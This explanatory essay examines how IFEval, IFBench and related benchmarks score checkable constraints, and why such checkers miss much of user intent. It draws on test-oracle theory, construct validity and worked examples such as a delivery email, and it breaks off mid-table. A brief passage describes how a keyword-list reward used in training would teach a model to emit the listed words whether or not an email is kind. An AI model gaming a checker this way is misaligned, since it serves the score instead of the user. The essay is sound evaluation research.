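# What benchmarks of checkable instructions miss about whether models follow user intent

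## Checkable instructions, test oracles and user intent

A large language model is a program that generates text in reply to a written prompt. Most people use one as a general assistant, typing what they want and getting back an email, a summary, a travel plan or a piece of code. Researchers call the ability to produce what the user asked for *instruction following*, and they have built many benchmarks to measure it. A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with a fixed method of scoring the answers.

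A prompt's *request* is the task itself, such as writing a blog post. A *constraint* is a stated condition on the answer, such as a length limit or a required word. The *user intent* is what the person wants from the answer, including the purpose of the request and any unstated expectations. A short program can check whether an answer meets some constraints, and two widely used benchmarks, IFEval and IFBench, score only such constraints. The scores are easy to compute and repeatable, and they are now high. How well they measure whether a model does what its users want depends on what the programs check, which is easiest to see on a single item.

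### One item, from prompt to verdict

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a set of 541 prompts. In one prompt, the user asks for a blog post on how best to sleep well at night, and the only constraint is that it be "at least 400 words".

The scoring program works from settings stored next to that sentence, not from the sentence itself. EvalScope's *IFEval*, a documentation page for a tool that runs benchmarks, shows the layout for a different item, which asks for a summary of the Wikipedia page on Raymond III, Count of Tripoli, in 300 or more words, with no commas and at least three highlighted sections. The item's record lists three constraint identifiers (commas, highlighted sections, number of words) and a block of parameters for each. In the length block, two fields have values, a relation ("at least") and a number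 (300). The record's target-answer field is blank.

In the same layout, the sleep prompt needs one identifier, for number of words, with the relation "at least" and the number 400. The settings specify neither the topic of sleep nor the blog post format.

Once the model has answered, the program counts the words and compares the total with 400. Someone had to decide what counts as a word, and Google Research's *instructions_util_test.py* (2024), a file of tests for the benchmark's counting functions, gives examples of that decision. Four words separated by commas count as four, and "Hyphenated-word has two word counts." counts as six because the hyphenated compound counts as two. If a post has 396 words when a person counts by the spaces, and five of them are "well-rested", "blue-light", "caffeine-free", "eight-hour" and "sleep-wake", the program counts 401 and the post passes.

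A *checker* is a program that decides whether one output meets one constraint and returns true or false. Many papers call it a "verifier". Suppose the instruction is to write a post on sleep hygiene of at least 400 words, and the checker tests the length. A careful post passes if it is long enough, but so does a pancake recipe of the same length, or the word "sleep" typed 400 times. An excellent post of 390 words fails. The checker is working correctly in each case, because it is only meant to test whether the text has at least 400 words.

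### How IFEval and IFBench are built

IFEval has 25 types of constraint in nine groups. Four types concern keywords (words to include, words to avoid, and how often a given word or letter must appear). Four concern length, and six concern visible format, such as bullet points, a title in double angular brackets, or a reply in JSON, a standard format for structured data. The rest cover the language of the reply, capital letters, commas, required openings and endings, placeholders, postscripts, repeating the prompt, and giving two answers. Zhou and colleagues chose these types because they considered them easy to verify or common in real use.

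Zhou and colleagues attached one to three randomly selected constraints to each base request. Random selection alone would have produced contradictions, such as five paragraphs in under 20 words, so they used a language model to find and remove illogical combinations. They then used a model again to vary the phrasing, and checked and edited every prompt by hand.

IFEval reports four scores, which result from two choices about how to score. One choice is whether to count constraints or prompts. *Instruction-level* accuracy is the share of all constraints that the answers meet, and *prompt-level* accuracy is the share of prompts where the answer meets every constraint. For example, an answer to the Raymond III prompt with 320 words, three highlighted sections and one comma breaks only the ban on commas, so it scores two out of three at instruction level and zero at prompt level.

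The other choice is between *strict* and *loose* scoring. In strict scoring, the checker runs once, on the unedited answer. Zhou and colleagues noticed that this rejects some answers most people would accept. If the user wants the email to end with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that line in bold, the markup characters make an exact string match fail. Loose scoring therefore accepts an answer if any of eight versions passes: the original, one without bold and italic markers, one without the first line (to skip openings like "Sure, here it is:"), one without the last line, and every combination of those edits.

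Loose scoring has a drawback that the team acknowledged. An advertisement that exceeds a 150-word limit can pass once the program drops the first line. Loose scoring doesn't change the result for the sleep item, because cutting lines never makes a text longer.

These choices change the scores considerably. GPT-4, whose answers the team collected in November 2023, scored 76.9% at prompt level and 83.6% at instruction level under strict scoring, and 79.3% and 85.4% under loose scoring. Google's PaLM 2 S, from August 2023, ranged from 43.1% for strict prompt-level accuracy to 59.1% for loose instruction-level accuracy. Because the same answers can produce scores 16 points apart, an "IFEval score" should not be used in a comparison without specifying which of the four measures it is. EvalScope treats strict prompt-level accuracy, the harshest, as the primary one.

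Zhou and colleagues used programs because they saw problems with both human graders and model judges. Human graders are slow and expensive, and a different group of them may reach different results. A *model judge*, a language model that grades another model's answer, gives misleading grades if it is weak. They also argued that the standard for an instruction such as "write with a funny tone" is unclear, whoever applies it. A program gives everyone the same verdict on the same text at almost no cost, but the benchmark can only score what a program can decide. The team conceded that even within that range, very few instructions are verifiable in every case.

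IFBench came two years later, because IFEval had become too easy. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) noted that many leading models scored above 80% on IFEval, including some as small as two billion parameters. They suspected that developers had trained their models on IFEval's 25 constraint types or close copies of them. Their new benchmark has 300 prompts and 58 constraint types that IFEval lacks. The team collected some of these by asking users of language models what constraints they had tried, and wrote others by hand to cover core skills like counting, formatting and copying. Several are deliberately difficult, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of declarative sentences to questions, writing every Nth word in French, or using every standard punctuation mark, including the interrobang.

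IFBench takes its requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, using only prompts that WildChat's makers had held back from release. Annotators checked that each constraint suited its request, and the researchers removed cases where a model could satisfy either the request or the constraint but not both. Scoring again has strict and loose versions. IFBench also has a multi-turn setting, where the model first answers the request and the user then asks for a rewrite that meets the constraint.

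Pyatkin and colleagues kept only constraints that they could easily check with a short Python function. They did this partly to make scores reproducible, which was also a goal of IFEval, and partly because the same function can be used in training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model generates many answers, a checker determines the reward for each one, and training shifts the model toward rewarded answers. The benchmark's checkers are then similar to the ones the model was trained to satisfy, which matters when interpreting its scores.

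Scores on both benchmarks have risen fast. In June 2026, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of 64 models on IFEval with a score of 0.950, according to LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results. When IFBench appeared in 2025, models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50%. By late November 2026, xAI's Grok 4.3 led Artificial Analysis' independent *IFBench Benchmark* with 83.3%, and Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 had 82.9% each. IFEval scores now leave little room to distinguish between good models, and this is increasingly true of IFBench. For a developer choosing between current models, it is more useful to know whether answers that pass the checks are also what the user wanted.

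### Test oracles and the oracle problem

Software testers have worked on this problem for decades, calling it the oracle problem. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues define a *test oracle* as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behavior of the system under test, and trace the term to William Howden's work in 1978. An oracle can be a program, a reference answer, a comparison between two outputs, or a person reading the output.

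Testing a system means doing something to it and observing what it does. In a benchmark, that means sending a prompt and collecting the answer. Barr and colleagues formally treat an oracle as a function D from a sequence of such actions and observations to true or false. The function may be partial, meaning it has no verdict for some sequences. They also allow a probabilistic version that returns a number between 0 and 1, for cases where the best available verdict is "probably acceptable".

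The *oracle problem* is the difficulty of telling whether the output for a given input is correct. According to the survey, methods for generating test inputs automatically had advanced a long way over nearly four decades, but automatic checking of outputs had received much less attention and remained a bottleneck. Elaine Weyuker described an extreme case, the "non-testable" program, which someone writes to find an answer nobody knows yet.

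The difficulty is slightly different when a language model writes a blog post. The problem is that there are far too many acceptable answers to list, not that the answer is unknown. Whether an answer is acceptable also depends partly on what the person who asked wanted. This is why the target field in the IFEval record is blank.

Barr and colleagues use two terms to describe the limits of a checker precisely. They compare a real oracle D with the *ground truth* G, an imaginary oracle that always gives the right verdict. D is *sound* if everything it accepts is correct, so D(a) implies G(a), and *complete* if it accepts everything that is correct, so G(a) implies D(a). An unsound oracle produces *false passes* by accepting answers that don't meet the requirement it was meant to check. An incomplete oracle produces *false fails* by rejecting answers that do meet the requirement. Barr and colleagues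 note that, in general, no oracle can be both sound and complete.

Whether the 400-word checker is sound depends entirely on what one puts in for G:

- Suppose G is "this text has at least 400 words". The checker is then almost perfectly sound and complete. Only disputes over hyphens and the like remain.
- Suppose G is "this is a post the user would accept", and the user needs 400 words because the website rejects anything shorter. Every acceptable post is then long enough, so the checker is complete, leaving counting disputes aside. A fail settles the matter. A pass settles very little, because the pancake recipe also passes.
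- Suppose G is again "a post the user would accept", but the user typed 400 as a rough indication of length. A good post of 390 words is now acceptable and the checker rejects it. The checker is neither sound nor complete.

The code is the same in all three cases, so calling a checker accurate means little without stating what it is accurate about. Most published claims of accuracy for these benchmarks concern only the first case.

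### Where the checkers fit among kinds of oracle

Barr and colleagues sort oracles by where the information about correctness comes from.

A *specified* oracle judges behavior against a formal specification, a description of what the system should do, written in a language precise enough for a machine. The specification can be partial, as with assertions, which are conditions that must hold at a certain point in a program. A *derived* oracle uses information from documentation, an earlier version of the system, a program that an independent team wrote for the same job, or a known relationship between several runs of one program. An *implicit* oracle needs no specification because it detects behavior that is a fault in nearly any system, such as a crash. Where no oracle can be automated, a *human* has to check the output, and research concentrates on reducing that effort.

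IFEval's checkers are specified oracles, though very partial ones. "At least" and "400" together form a small formal specification, and the checker is an assertion about the output. The obstacles that the survey lists for specified oracles apply to IFEval too. Often no formal specification exists, as with a funny tone, and one that does exist may be imprecise. Someone also has to map the concrete output onto the terms of the specification, which is difficult for the bold postscript and the hyphenated words. Loose scoring is a workaround for this mapping problem, but it doesn't supply the missing specification for everything else the user wanted.

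Some developers have added implicit oracles to the explicit checks. *Jais 2* (2026), the technical report on a family of Arabic-centric language models, describes IFEval-style scoring in which an answer gets zero if it is in the wrong language, incoherent or excessively repetitive, however many explicit constraints it meets. The report's rationale is that language and coherence are prerequisites for following instructions. Under such a rule, the word "sleep" typed 400 times would fail, but a fluent pancake recipe in the right language would presumably still pass. The rule also brings back some of the judgment that IFEval was designed to remove, because a program can detect a language much more easily than it can decide whether a text is incoherent.

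Human oracles can notice problems nobody planned for. The software-testing consultancy DevelopSense points out that to program a machine to observe something, someone must first anticipate it and encode it. An editor who receives the sleep post may see that it recommends a dangerous dose of a sleeping pill, which no one would have written a checker for when the prompt was about length.

People are fallible too. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, an essay on how to train testers, treats all oracles as heuristics, useful tools that sometimes point to the wrong decision. Barr and colleagues mention a more philosophical position, that human judgment is the standard and so cannot be wrong. For a blog post, that position has some appeal when the person judging it is the one who asked for it, but much less when the judge is a hired annotator guessing what a stranger wanted.

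Most research on test oracles has dealt with cases where an automatic oracle exists. Barr and colleagues found 694 publications on test oracles from 1978 to 2012, of which 317 concerned specified oracles, 245 derived oracles and 76 implicit oracles. Only 56 dealt with cases where no automatic oracle exists, as is usual for open-ended writing. These counts are rough because they come from keyword searches, but the imbalance is large.

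### Verification, validation and what the user meant

Software engineers distinguish *verification*, which is checking that a product meets its specification, from *validation*, which is checking that the specification describes what people need. Barry Boehm, an American software engineer, gave the distinction its best-known form around 1980: in verification a team asks whether it is building the product right, and in validation whether it is building the right product.

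In the sleep item, a person puts part of what they want into a sentence, a benchmark designer turns part of that sentence into settings, and a programmer turns the settings into code. Some of what the person wanted can be lost at each step. IFEval verifies the answer against the settings, but nothing in its procedure validates the settings against what the person wanted.

IFEval also has no users with whom to validate its items, because it attaches constraints at random to artificial prompts. One prompt combines a question about satellite timestamps on Android phones with a demand that the letter n appear at least three times. Another asks for a cover letter that uses the word "the" at most once, and it is hard to imagine why a user would want that. IFBench is better in this respect because its requests come from real conversations, but the researchers added the constraints afterwards. The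 person who wrote the request never wanted the 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. Such items can still test whether a model is able to obey an odd condition, but not whether obeying it served anyone.

With a real user, the wish itself has layers, and an answer can succeed at one and fail at another.

**The literal instruction** is what the words state. For the sleep post, it is to write a blog post about sleep of at least 400 words.

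**What the user meant** can differ from the wording. An IFEval prompt for a love story describes the woman as having "turrets", by which the writer almost certainly meant Tourette's, the neurological condition. A story about a woman with fortified towers would follow the text but miss the meaning. The item's constraints are at least four marked sections and at least 100 sentences, so a checker would pass either story. With the sleep post, the user presumably meant 400 words of actual content, but padding would also satisfy the word count.

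**The purpose of a request** is usually unstated. The sleep post might be for a clinic's website, a mattress shop or a school assignment. Each purpose calls for a different post, so a model may have to guess the purpose or ask.

**Standing expectations** apply to nearly every request, so people rarely write them down. The post should be coherent, true, in the language of the prompt, and not copied from someone else's article. The Jais 2 scoring rule makes a few of these expectations conditions for getting any score.

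The developers of the leading models now describe the behavior they want in similar terms. In its Model Spec, a public guide to model behavior, OpenAI tells its models to consider the intent and context behind an instruction as well as its wording. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, distinguishes a person's immediate desires, which Claude should read neither too literally nor too liberally, from their final goals and their "background desiderata", the unstated standards an answer should meet. These three categories correspond fairly closely to the layers above, except that the literal instruction and its meaning are combined.

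Neither company treats explicit constraints as optional. A user who writes "at least 400 words" normally wants at least 400 words, and a model that ignores the number has failed at the most basic layer. So a checker for stated constraints tests something both companies want. But their targets also include the other layers, which a checker that reads one stored number can't test.

### Construct validity

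The underlying issue is what psychologists call *construct validity*, the degree to which a score measures the quality it is said to measure. A *construct* is a quality, such as intelligence, anxiety or reading ability, that nobody can observe directly and that a test measures through something observable. Instruction following is also a construct, and the checkers' results are the observable part.

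Benchmarks of checkable instructions have both of the main problems that Samuel Messick, an American psychologist who worked on educational testing, identified in test scores. A test can cover too little of the quality it is meant to measure, which he called construct underrepresentation, or its scores can reflect something other than that quality, which he called construct-irrelevant variance.

It is easier to show that the checks cover too little, because the evidence is in the prompts themselves. In one IFEval item, the user wants a song about innovation, with a positive tone that appeals to teenagers, in double quotation marks. Only the quotation marks match one of the 25 constraint types. Tone, audience and subject are also instructions, and a person would notice at once if the model had ignored them, but they don't affect the score. Pyatkin and colleagues list the same weakness among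 the limitations of IFBench. Many constraints that users write in practice can't be easily verified, so the benchmark leaves them out, and the ones that remain can seem contrived. This is a selection effect, since the designers started from what users ask for and kept only what a short Python function could check.

A benchmark score can reflect something other than the skill it is meant to measure, and the best example is familiarity with the test. In 2025 measurements by Pyatkin and colleagues, Tülu 3 8B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, scored 82.4 on IFEval and 28.9 on IFBench, although the two benchmarks pose the same kind of task and score it in the same way. The researchers conclude that most models have overfitted to IFEval's small set of 25 constraints and have learned much less of the general skill. This is plausible because some developers train models on the constraint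 types that IFEval tests. The technical report on Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B, for example, describes synthetic training data built from IFEval's list of them.

The gap alone does not prove the point, because IFBench includes challenging constraints by design, so some of the drop must come from harder items rather than unfamiliar ones. The IFBench training experiments are better evidence, since adding IFEval's constraint types to the training mix mattered much less for IFBench than for IFEval. Both explanations are probably true in part. Either way, 82% on IFEval was a poor guide to how the model would handle a constraint it had not seen before.

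These problems are common well beyond instruction following. In *Measuring What Matters*, Andrew Bean and colleagues (2025) had 29 expert reviewers examine 445 language-model benchmarks and found recurring weaknesses in how the benchmarks define the quality they are meant to measure, choose tasks and score answers. They recommend, among other things, that designers define what they are measuring, measure only that, and explicitly justify the claims they draw from the score.

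IFEval does poorly on the first recommendation, mostly because of how people describe it. Its full name implies that it evaluates instruction following in general. EvalScope's documentation goes further, listing "instruction comprehension" among the things IFEval tests and stating that the evaluation criteria contain no ambiguity, although Zhou and colleagues had written about ambiguous cases in their own introduction. Pyatkin and colleagues use a narrower label, "precise instruction following", and tie it to output constraints that a program can verify, which makes the score easier to defend. Their results also suggest why the wider label would be unsafe, since models they trained on checkers' verdicts met more constraints, but a model judge rated those models' answers lower on the request itself.

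IFBench may now have the familiarity problem too. Artificial Analysis still describes its 58 constraints as "out-of-domain", which was accurate in 2025, when no developer had seen them. But the benchmark's release included the constraints, the code that checks them and 29 further constraints meant for training. If a model scores 83% in late 2026, it may have become much better at obeying unfamiliar constraints, or its developers may have trained it on very similar ones, and the score can't distinguish between the two.

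## Sorting a user's requirements by how they can be checked

The first step in testing a language model is to write down the claim that the score must support. A few hundred prompts with word limits, plus a program that counts words, could support the claim "The model keeps to stated length limits." The same test would give very little support to the much larger claim "The model does what our users want," so its construct validity depends on which claim is being made.

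Almost any benchmark can support the broad claim that one model is generally stronger than another. *WildIFEval* (Lior, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) built a benchmark from instructions in real chats and compared its ranking of models with the rankings from older benchmarks. It used Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. Tau was 0.9 with IFEval and 0.96 with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects that has no writing tasks. The models came from 2024 families such as Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 and varied enormously in size, and larger models tend to do better on every kind of test. The high tau with IFEval is therefore not good evidence that IFEval measures how well models meet real users' demands, because it may only show that both benchmarks rank stronger models higher.

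### The delivery email

Suppose the owner of a small company types this into an assistant:

> Write an email of at most 120 words telling our customers that Friday's delivery is late. Keep it warm, and do not promise a refund.

Suppose also that the claim to test is that the owner could send the model's email without editing it. The wording contains six requirements. The text must:

- be an email
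- have at most 120 words
- address the company's customers
- tell them that Friday's delivery is late
- be warm
- not promise a refund

The owner would expect more than this. The email shouldn't give a reason for the delay or a new delivery date, because the owner supplied neither and the model would have to invent them. It shouldn't offer a discount or free shipping, since the owner ruled out promising refunds, presumably to limit the cost of the delay. It also shouldn't tell customers that they can't have a refund, because the owner only asked the model not to promise refunds, and some customers may be entitled to them. The email should be ready to send, with no placeholders like "[insert new date]". If the model has access to the company's mail account, it should write the email and let the owner send it.

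Unlike the stated requirements, which are all in the request, the unstated ones can't be listed completely. Another tester would add more, and the owner might disagree with some.

### Six classes

How a tester can check a requirement depends on what they need in hand to decide it.

| Class | What the tester needs | Examples from the delivery email |
|---|---|---|
| Code on the output alone | The text of the email | At most 120 words |
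| Code with a reference or a running environment | Order records to compare with the text, or a system in which to try it out | An order number in the email matches the records; a tracking link opens |
| Comparison of several answers | Emails written for related requests | With "Tuesday" in the request instead of "Friday", the email names Tuesday and is otherwise equivalent |
| Judgment | A person or a model judge | Warm; says that the delivery is late; promises no refund in any wording |
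| Record of the work | A log of what the assistant did | Wrote the email but did not send it |
| Unstated | Someone who notices the requirement | No invented reason or new date; no other compensation |

The "unstated" class overlaps with the others because it describes where a requirement comes from, not how to check it. Once written down, an unstated requirement also fits one of the other classes. For example, a program can search for "[insert new date]", a tester can check the log to see whether the assistant sent anything, and a reader can tell whether the email offers other compensation. The class is still useful because a tester who works only from the wording of the request will miss these requirements.

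A sensible rule is to put each requirement in the class that takes the least work to check but can still settle it. Checking often takes more work than it first seems to need. For example, someone has to read a message to check that it "tells them that Friday's delivery is late". A program that searches for "Friday" and "late" would reject "your Friday order is running behind schedule", which gives the news, and accept "it's not too late to order for Friday", which doesn't.

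A requirement's class can also depend on the claim being tested. A model may write warm emails even when no one asks for warmth. A warm email is then evidence that the model's emails are warm, but not that the model follows instructions about tone. Testing the second claim requires comparing emails written with and without the instruction.

In *Harness-IF*, Huang, Que and colleagues (July 2026) made this comparison for coding agents, which are models that edit and run software with little supervision. They labeled each rule by whether it agreed with what models do unprompted. They based the labels for 287 rules on how nine model versions did the task without seeing the rule, and used earlier labels for most of the others. They then tested 12 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Every model scored 3.6 to 7.4 percentage points lower on the rules that went against default behavior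 than on the rules overall. An ordinary compliance score therefore partly reflects things the model would have done without being told.

### How real requirements divide

Data on how real requirements fall into these classes is incomplete, and each dataset's figures depend heavily on how its makers chose what to include.

For ordinary chats, the benchmark from Lior and colleagues is the most useful source. They built it from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations between people and chatbots. The first version, from March 2025, had 11,813 tasks. The October 2025 revision has 7,523 tasks and 24,731 constraints, a little over three per task. A language model split each request into constraints and sorted them into eight types: things to include or avoid, focus or emphasis, length, format and structure, style and tone, persona and role, general quality, and editing of a supplied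 text. The first two types were the most common, and editing was the least common.

A program can decide most length constraints and many format constraints from the output alone. It can also decide some editing constraints if it has the original text, such as a request to change 75% of the words. The two most common types of constraint concern content, where a program is less reliable. In one task, the user wants a poem about a puppy who is nervous about adoption but ends up loving his family. It should have 16 lines, mention his black spots, and include at least two lines of dialogue from the family. A program can easily count the lines, but a search for "black spots" would miss "spots as black as coal". Someone has to follow the story to decide whether the family speaks at least two of the lines.

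The requirement to write a story isn't among the three constraints, because the splitting procedure separates the task from the conditions on it. A 16-line poem about a fearless puppy could therefore meet all three. The constraint types are also rough. One user wanted a literature review to be "concise and academic", and the dataset classifies that constraint as length, although a word count can't show whether a text is academic. Lior and colleagues acknowledge that neither the splitting nor the sorting is always clear-cut.

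Their selection favored requests with explicit constraints. They took only the first message of each conversation and removed messages that were not in English, involved code or contained toxic language. They then had a model decide whether each remaining message was a task with constraints, and kept the 10% it was most certain about. They also told the model to reject any task where the assistant would need to ask a follow-up question first. The delivery request would probably get through this filter, but "Tell customers Friday's late" probably wouldn't, because it leaves far more unsaid.

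Even among the remaining tasks, a model shouldn't meet every constraint. Lior and colleagues noticed that some tasks with many constraints were attempts to trick a model into producing toxic or controversial statements.

Huang and colleagues built a library of 642 rules for coding agents. They surveyed instruction files in public GitHub projects, rewrote recurring requirements as single rules, and filled gaps with rules that a model proposed and people reviewed. Each rule is tagged *deterministic* if a program can check it, *rubric* if a model judge can check it against written criteria, or *subjective* if only a person can check it. Their example of a subjective quality is aesthetic fluency.

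The paper does not count the rules under each tag, but it does break down 37,616 pass-or-fail verdicts from the main test by how the scoring system reached them:

| Method | How it works | Share of verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Model judge | A model reads the run and applies written criteria | 68.5% |
| Hybrid | A program narrows down the cases and a model judge settles them | 18.2% |
| Text pattern | A program searches the final message or a file | 8.8% |
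| Command output | A program runs a script and reads the result | 2.7% |
| Code structure | A program examines how the generated code is built | 1.0% |
| Cross-file check | A program tests whether files are consistent with each other | 0.9% |

Programs alone decided about 13% of the verdicts. This is low, given that Huang and colleagues admitted only rules they considered verifiable and left subjective ones out of the scoring. The figure covers only coding. Professional writing is the largest family in the library, with 28% of the rules, but none of its rules appear in the main test. The delivery email would belong to that family.

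The mix of methods affects how far one can trust a score. When Claude Opus 4.7 rejudged a sample of GPT-5.2's verdicts, the two judges agreed on only 62.1% of the 116 cases where both gave a clear answer. The mix can also change the size of a finding. The average gap between all rules and those that go against default behavior was 5.8 points over all verdicts, but 13.1 points over the verdicts that programs alone decided, partly because programs check a different selection of rules. A single average over several classes hides such differences, so it is better to report a separate score for each class.

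Coding also shows how large the "record of the work" class can be. *ANCHOR* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) compiles 2,836 constraints for coding tasks in ten categories. Workflow accounts for 512, such as reproducing a bug before fixing it, and the agent's use of tools accounts for 371. Together these make up 31% of the total, and the finished code alone would rarely show whether the agent had obeyed them. Some of the 530 constraints on testing and the 231 on the format and content of the agent's report also need a log, for example to check whether the agent ran the tests it says it ran.

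These shares also depend on which constraints were selected. Zhu and colleagues drew their categories from real developers' interactions with agents, but a model wrote the individual constraints, and each one had to allow an objective pass or fail. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2026) set a similar condition in *OCTOBENCH*. They designed the tasks to avoid subjective judgment, then had model judges decide all 7,098 yes-or-no checks on logged runs of coding agents. In such benchmarks, "objective" means that a check should have a clear yes-or-no answer, which is a much weaker requirement than having an answer that a program can determine.

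None of these datasets gives a general estimate of what share of users' requirements a program can check. A company that needs this figure for its own users has to sort a sample of their requests before anyone removes the ones that are hard to check.

### Turning instructions into checks

If programs can check so few requirements as users state them, one response is to convert more of them into a form that programs can check. Two systems from 2026 attempt this for software.

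*ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) turns the instructions that developers write for coding agents, often in a file named AGENTS.md, into checks. It first splits a file into separate instructions and keeps the headings above each one, because "Use pytest" under "Backend" and "Testing" does not apply to the whole project. Next, a model rewrites each instruction so that it makes sense by itself and assigns it to a kind of check. A coding agent then writes the check as a short program.

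Sharma illustrates the results with the instruction file for Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor. The file forbids a certain build command, and ContextCov produces a check that intercepts the command before it runs. ContextCov turns a rule about parentheses into a search through the structure of the code. For rules about which parts of the project may depend on which others, it maps the dependencies and looks for forbidden ones.

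Two kinds of instruction were hard to convert into checks. The same file tells developers not to use another component's storage keys just to change that component. Applying this rule requires knowing why the code uses the key, so ContextCov has a model judge decide and issues only a warning, because the judge may be wrong. Sharma also excludes instructions that are missing or too ambiguous, arguing that no one can enforce them reliably without knowing more about the author's intent.

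Converting a rule into a check can also change the rule without anyone noticing. The excerpt from the Visual Studio Code file describes four subfolders of a folder called "workbench" but doesn't say that others are forbidden. In Sharma's illustration, the corresponding check rejects a new file placed directly in "workbench" because the folder "only allows" those four. The check would work as written but wrongly fail a developer who had a good reason to add a fifth.

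*FlowCheck* (Vir, Chilton and colleagues, 2026) instead has the user state the requirement in a checkable form from the start. It is designed for people who build web applications by describing them to a model and do not read the code. In one example, a shopper enters a promotional code and the page displays "Discount applied!", but the total stays the same. With FlowCheck, the application's owner selects the button and the total on the screen and specifies that clicking the button must update the total.

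FlowCheck expresses such constraints in the form P(event | action) = 1 or 0. For instance, P(w(cartCount) | A(addCharger)) = 1 means that whenever the user clicks the button that adds a charger (the action A), the application must write a new value (w) to the cart count. A 1 means that every path through the code after the action must lead to the event, and a 0 means that no path may, so the system does not estimate any probabilities. A source code analysis tool then searches for paths that break the rule, without running the application.

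To find out what such constraints would need to cover, Vir and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V3 and the commercial service Lovable each build four applications, and found 23 distinct failures. FlowCheck's constraints could fully express and check 11 of them (48%). In a separate test, the researchers planted 30 violations in applications generated by Claude Code. FlowCheck caught all 30 with no false alarms, while Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the models prompted to look for bugs, found 26. But the researchers planted only violations of constraints that FlowCheck can express, so 11 out of 23 is the better guide to how much it can express and check.

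FlowCheck can't check anything that depends on running the application, such as the value an outside service returns or an error that occurs only when two events happen in a particular order. Dragging and swiping may also need checks while the application runs. Vir and colleagues deliberately restricted users to constraints that the system can check from the code.

The user still has to think of the requirement. In one of the applications, a list of speakers disappeared when the page reloaded. The prompt contained the phrase "my speaker list" but nothing about saving it. FlowCheck can test whether data survives a reload, but only after someone has specified that it should.

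### When "warm" becomes a word list

More effort may not make most of what users want checkable, even though these are early systems and models have reduced the work by writing the checking programs. Laborious programming was not the obstacle in most of the cases that remained in both systems. Some depended on information that isn't in the code, and others on what the author meant. Software is also a favorable case, because code has a formal structure that a program can search, and an email has much less of it.

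The word "warm" in the delivery request is a good test of the reply. Suppose an engineer decides that an email is warm if it contains at least two of "sorry", "thank you", "appreciate" and "understand". This email passes:

> Friday's delivery is late. We are sorry. Thank you for not contacting us about this, as we have nothing to add.

This one fails, because it contains none of the four:

> Hi everyone, Friday's delivery is running late. We know some of you had weekend plans that depended on it. If the delay leaves you stuck, reply to this email and one of us will try to help.

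The engineer can ban "nothing to add" and put "we know" and "do what we can" on the list, which will correct both verdicts, but the next pair of emails will need other changes. A longer list makes fewer mistakes on the emails the engineer has seen, but it still judges warmth by separate words, when much of it depends on how the sentences fit the situation. "We're so sorry!" may sound kind after a first late delivery and insulting after a fifth, yet a list that scores only the email gives both the same credit. If developers also use the list as a reward in RLVR, they train the model to produce the listed words whether or not the email is kind.

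The engineer could instead collect people's ratings of many emails and train a classifier to predict them. The classifier would handle new wording far better than a list, and it could give the same verdict every time. But its verdict would be a prediction of how the raters would judge the email, so the engineer would have to compare it with people's judgments before relying on it, as with a model judge. The requirement would still belong in the judgment class, even though no person would read each email.

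The optimist is right when the owner replaces the old requirement with a new one. After seeing a few drafts, the owner might decide that "warm" means a greeting, an apology near the start and the name of someone to contact. A program with a list of staff names could check most of that, and the conversion would lose nothing the owner cares about. If an engineer picked the same three features without consulting the owner, the code would be identical, but there would be no evidence that it checks what the owner wanted.

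Even if the word list is sometimes wrong, it can serve as a warning, like ContextCov's, that flags emails for a person to read. The person would then check any email with none of the four words, instead of the list failing it automatically. The list would still miss the cold email above, so the person would also need to read a sample of the unflagged emails.

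## Writing a checker and testing the checker

Even the length limit, which looks like the easiest part of the delivery email to program, depends on which text the checker counts. Suppose a model replies with an eight-word opening line, "Sure, here's a warm email for your customers:", then a six-word subject line, "Subject: Your Friday delivery is late", and then a 112-word body. The count is 112 for the body alone, 118 with the subject line, and 126 for the whole reply. Only the last count exceeds the limit of 120.

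The request doesn't specify which count to use, but the claim under test is that the owner can send the email without editing it. Customers will read the subject line and the body, so those are the words to count. The opening line before the email is a separate fault, because the owner would have to delete it. Separate checkers for length and for text before the email are better, since a fail from a combined checker could mean either problem.

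Other constraints need similar decisions. If the owner had asked for at most five sentences, the programmer would have to decide whether the subject line is a sentence. A program that uses periods to count sentences would join the subject line to whatever follows it, and might count extra sentences in "before 9 a.m. on Monday". *CAPITU* (2026), an IFEval-style benchmark for Brazilian Portuguese, has prompts that require words ending in -inho or -inha, which usually mark a diminutive. Its checker tests only the ending, so it would also count "vizinho", which means "neighbor" and is not a diminutive.

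### What loose scoring forgives

Under IFEval's loose scoring, an answer passes if it meets the constraint either as written or after the program removes its first or last line. This settles some of these questions for every constraint at once. For the email above, the program removes "Sure, here's a warm email", and the remaining 118 words rightly pass.

The same edits can also make the checker accept an answer that is too long or contains a banned word. Suppose the email ends with "P.S. We will refund your order in full." and the word "refund" is banned. The email fails under strict scoring. Under loose scoring, the checker also tries the version without the last line, finds no "refund" and accepts the email, although customers would still read the P.S. Because of this risk, Zhou and colleagues recommended loose scoring only as a complement to strict scoring.

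The choice between strict and loose scoring can also change how models compare. When a *CAPITU* prompt required the answer to begin with the word "Observando", Claude Haiku 4.5 began with a heading whose first word was "Observando". The strict checker failed it because the first character was the "#" that marks a heading. The model made this kind of mistake on 13 prompts. It scored 73.5% overall under strict scoring and 84.0% under loose scoring, while GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort scored 98.5% under both, so loose scoring narrows the gap between them from 25 points to 14.5.

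Which figure is correct depends on where the user reads the text. A user whose chat window renders headings would see "Observando" first, while one who pastes the text into a plain form would see the "#".

### A checker for "do not promise a refund"

The simplest checker for this constraint rejects any email that contains the letters "refund". We can test it with ten emails that are identical except for one sentence, after a person labels whether each one promises a refund.

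| Sentence in the email | Promises a refund? | Checker |
|---|---|---|
| Thank you for bearing with us. | No | Accepts |
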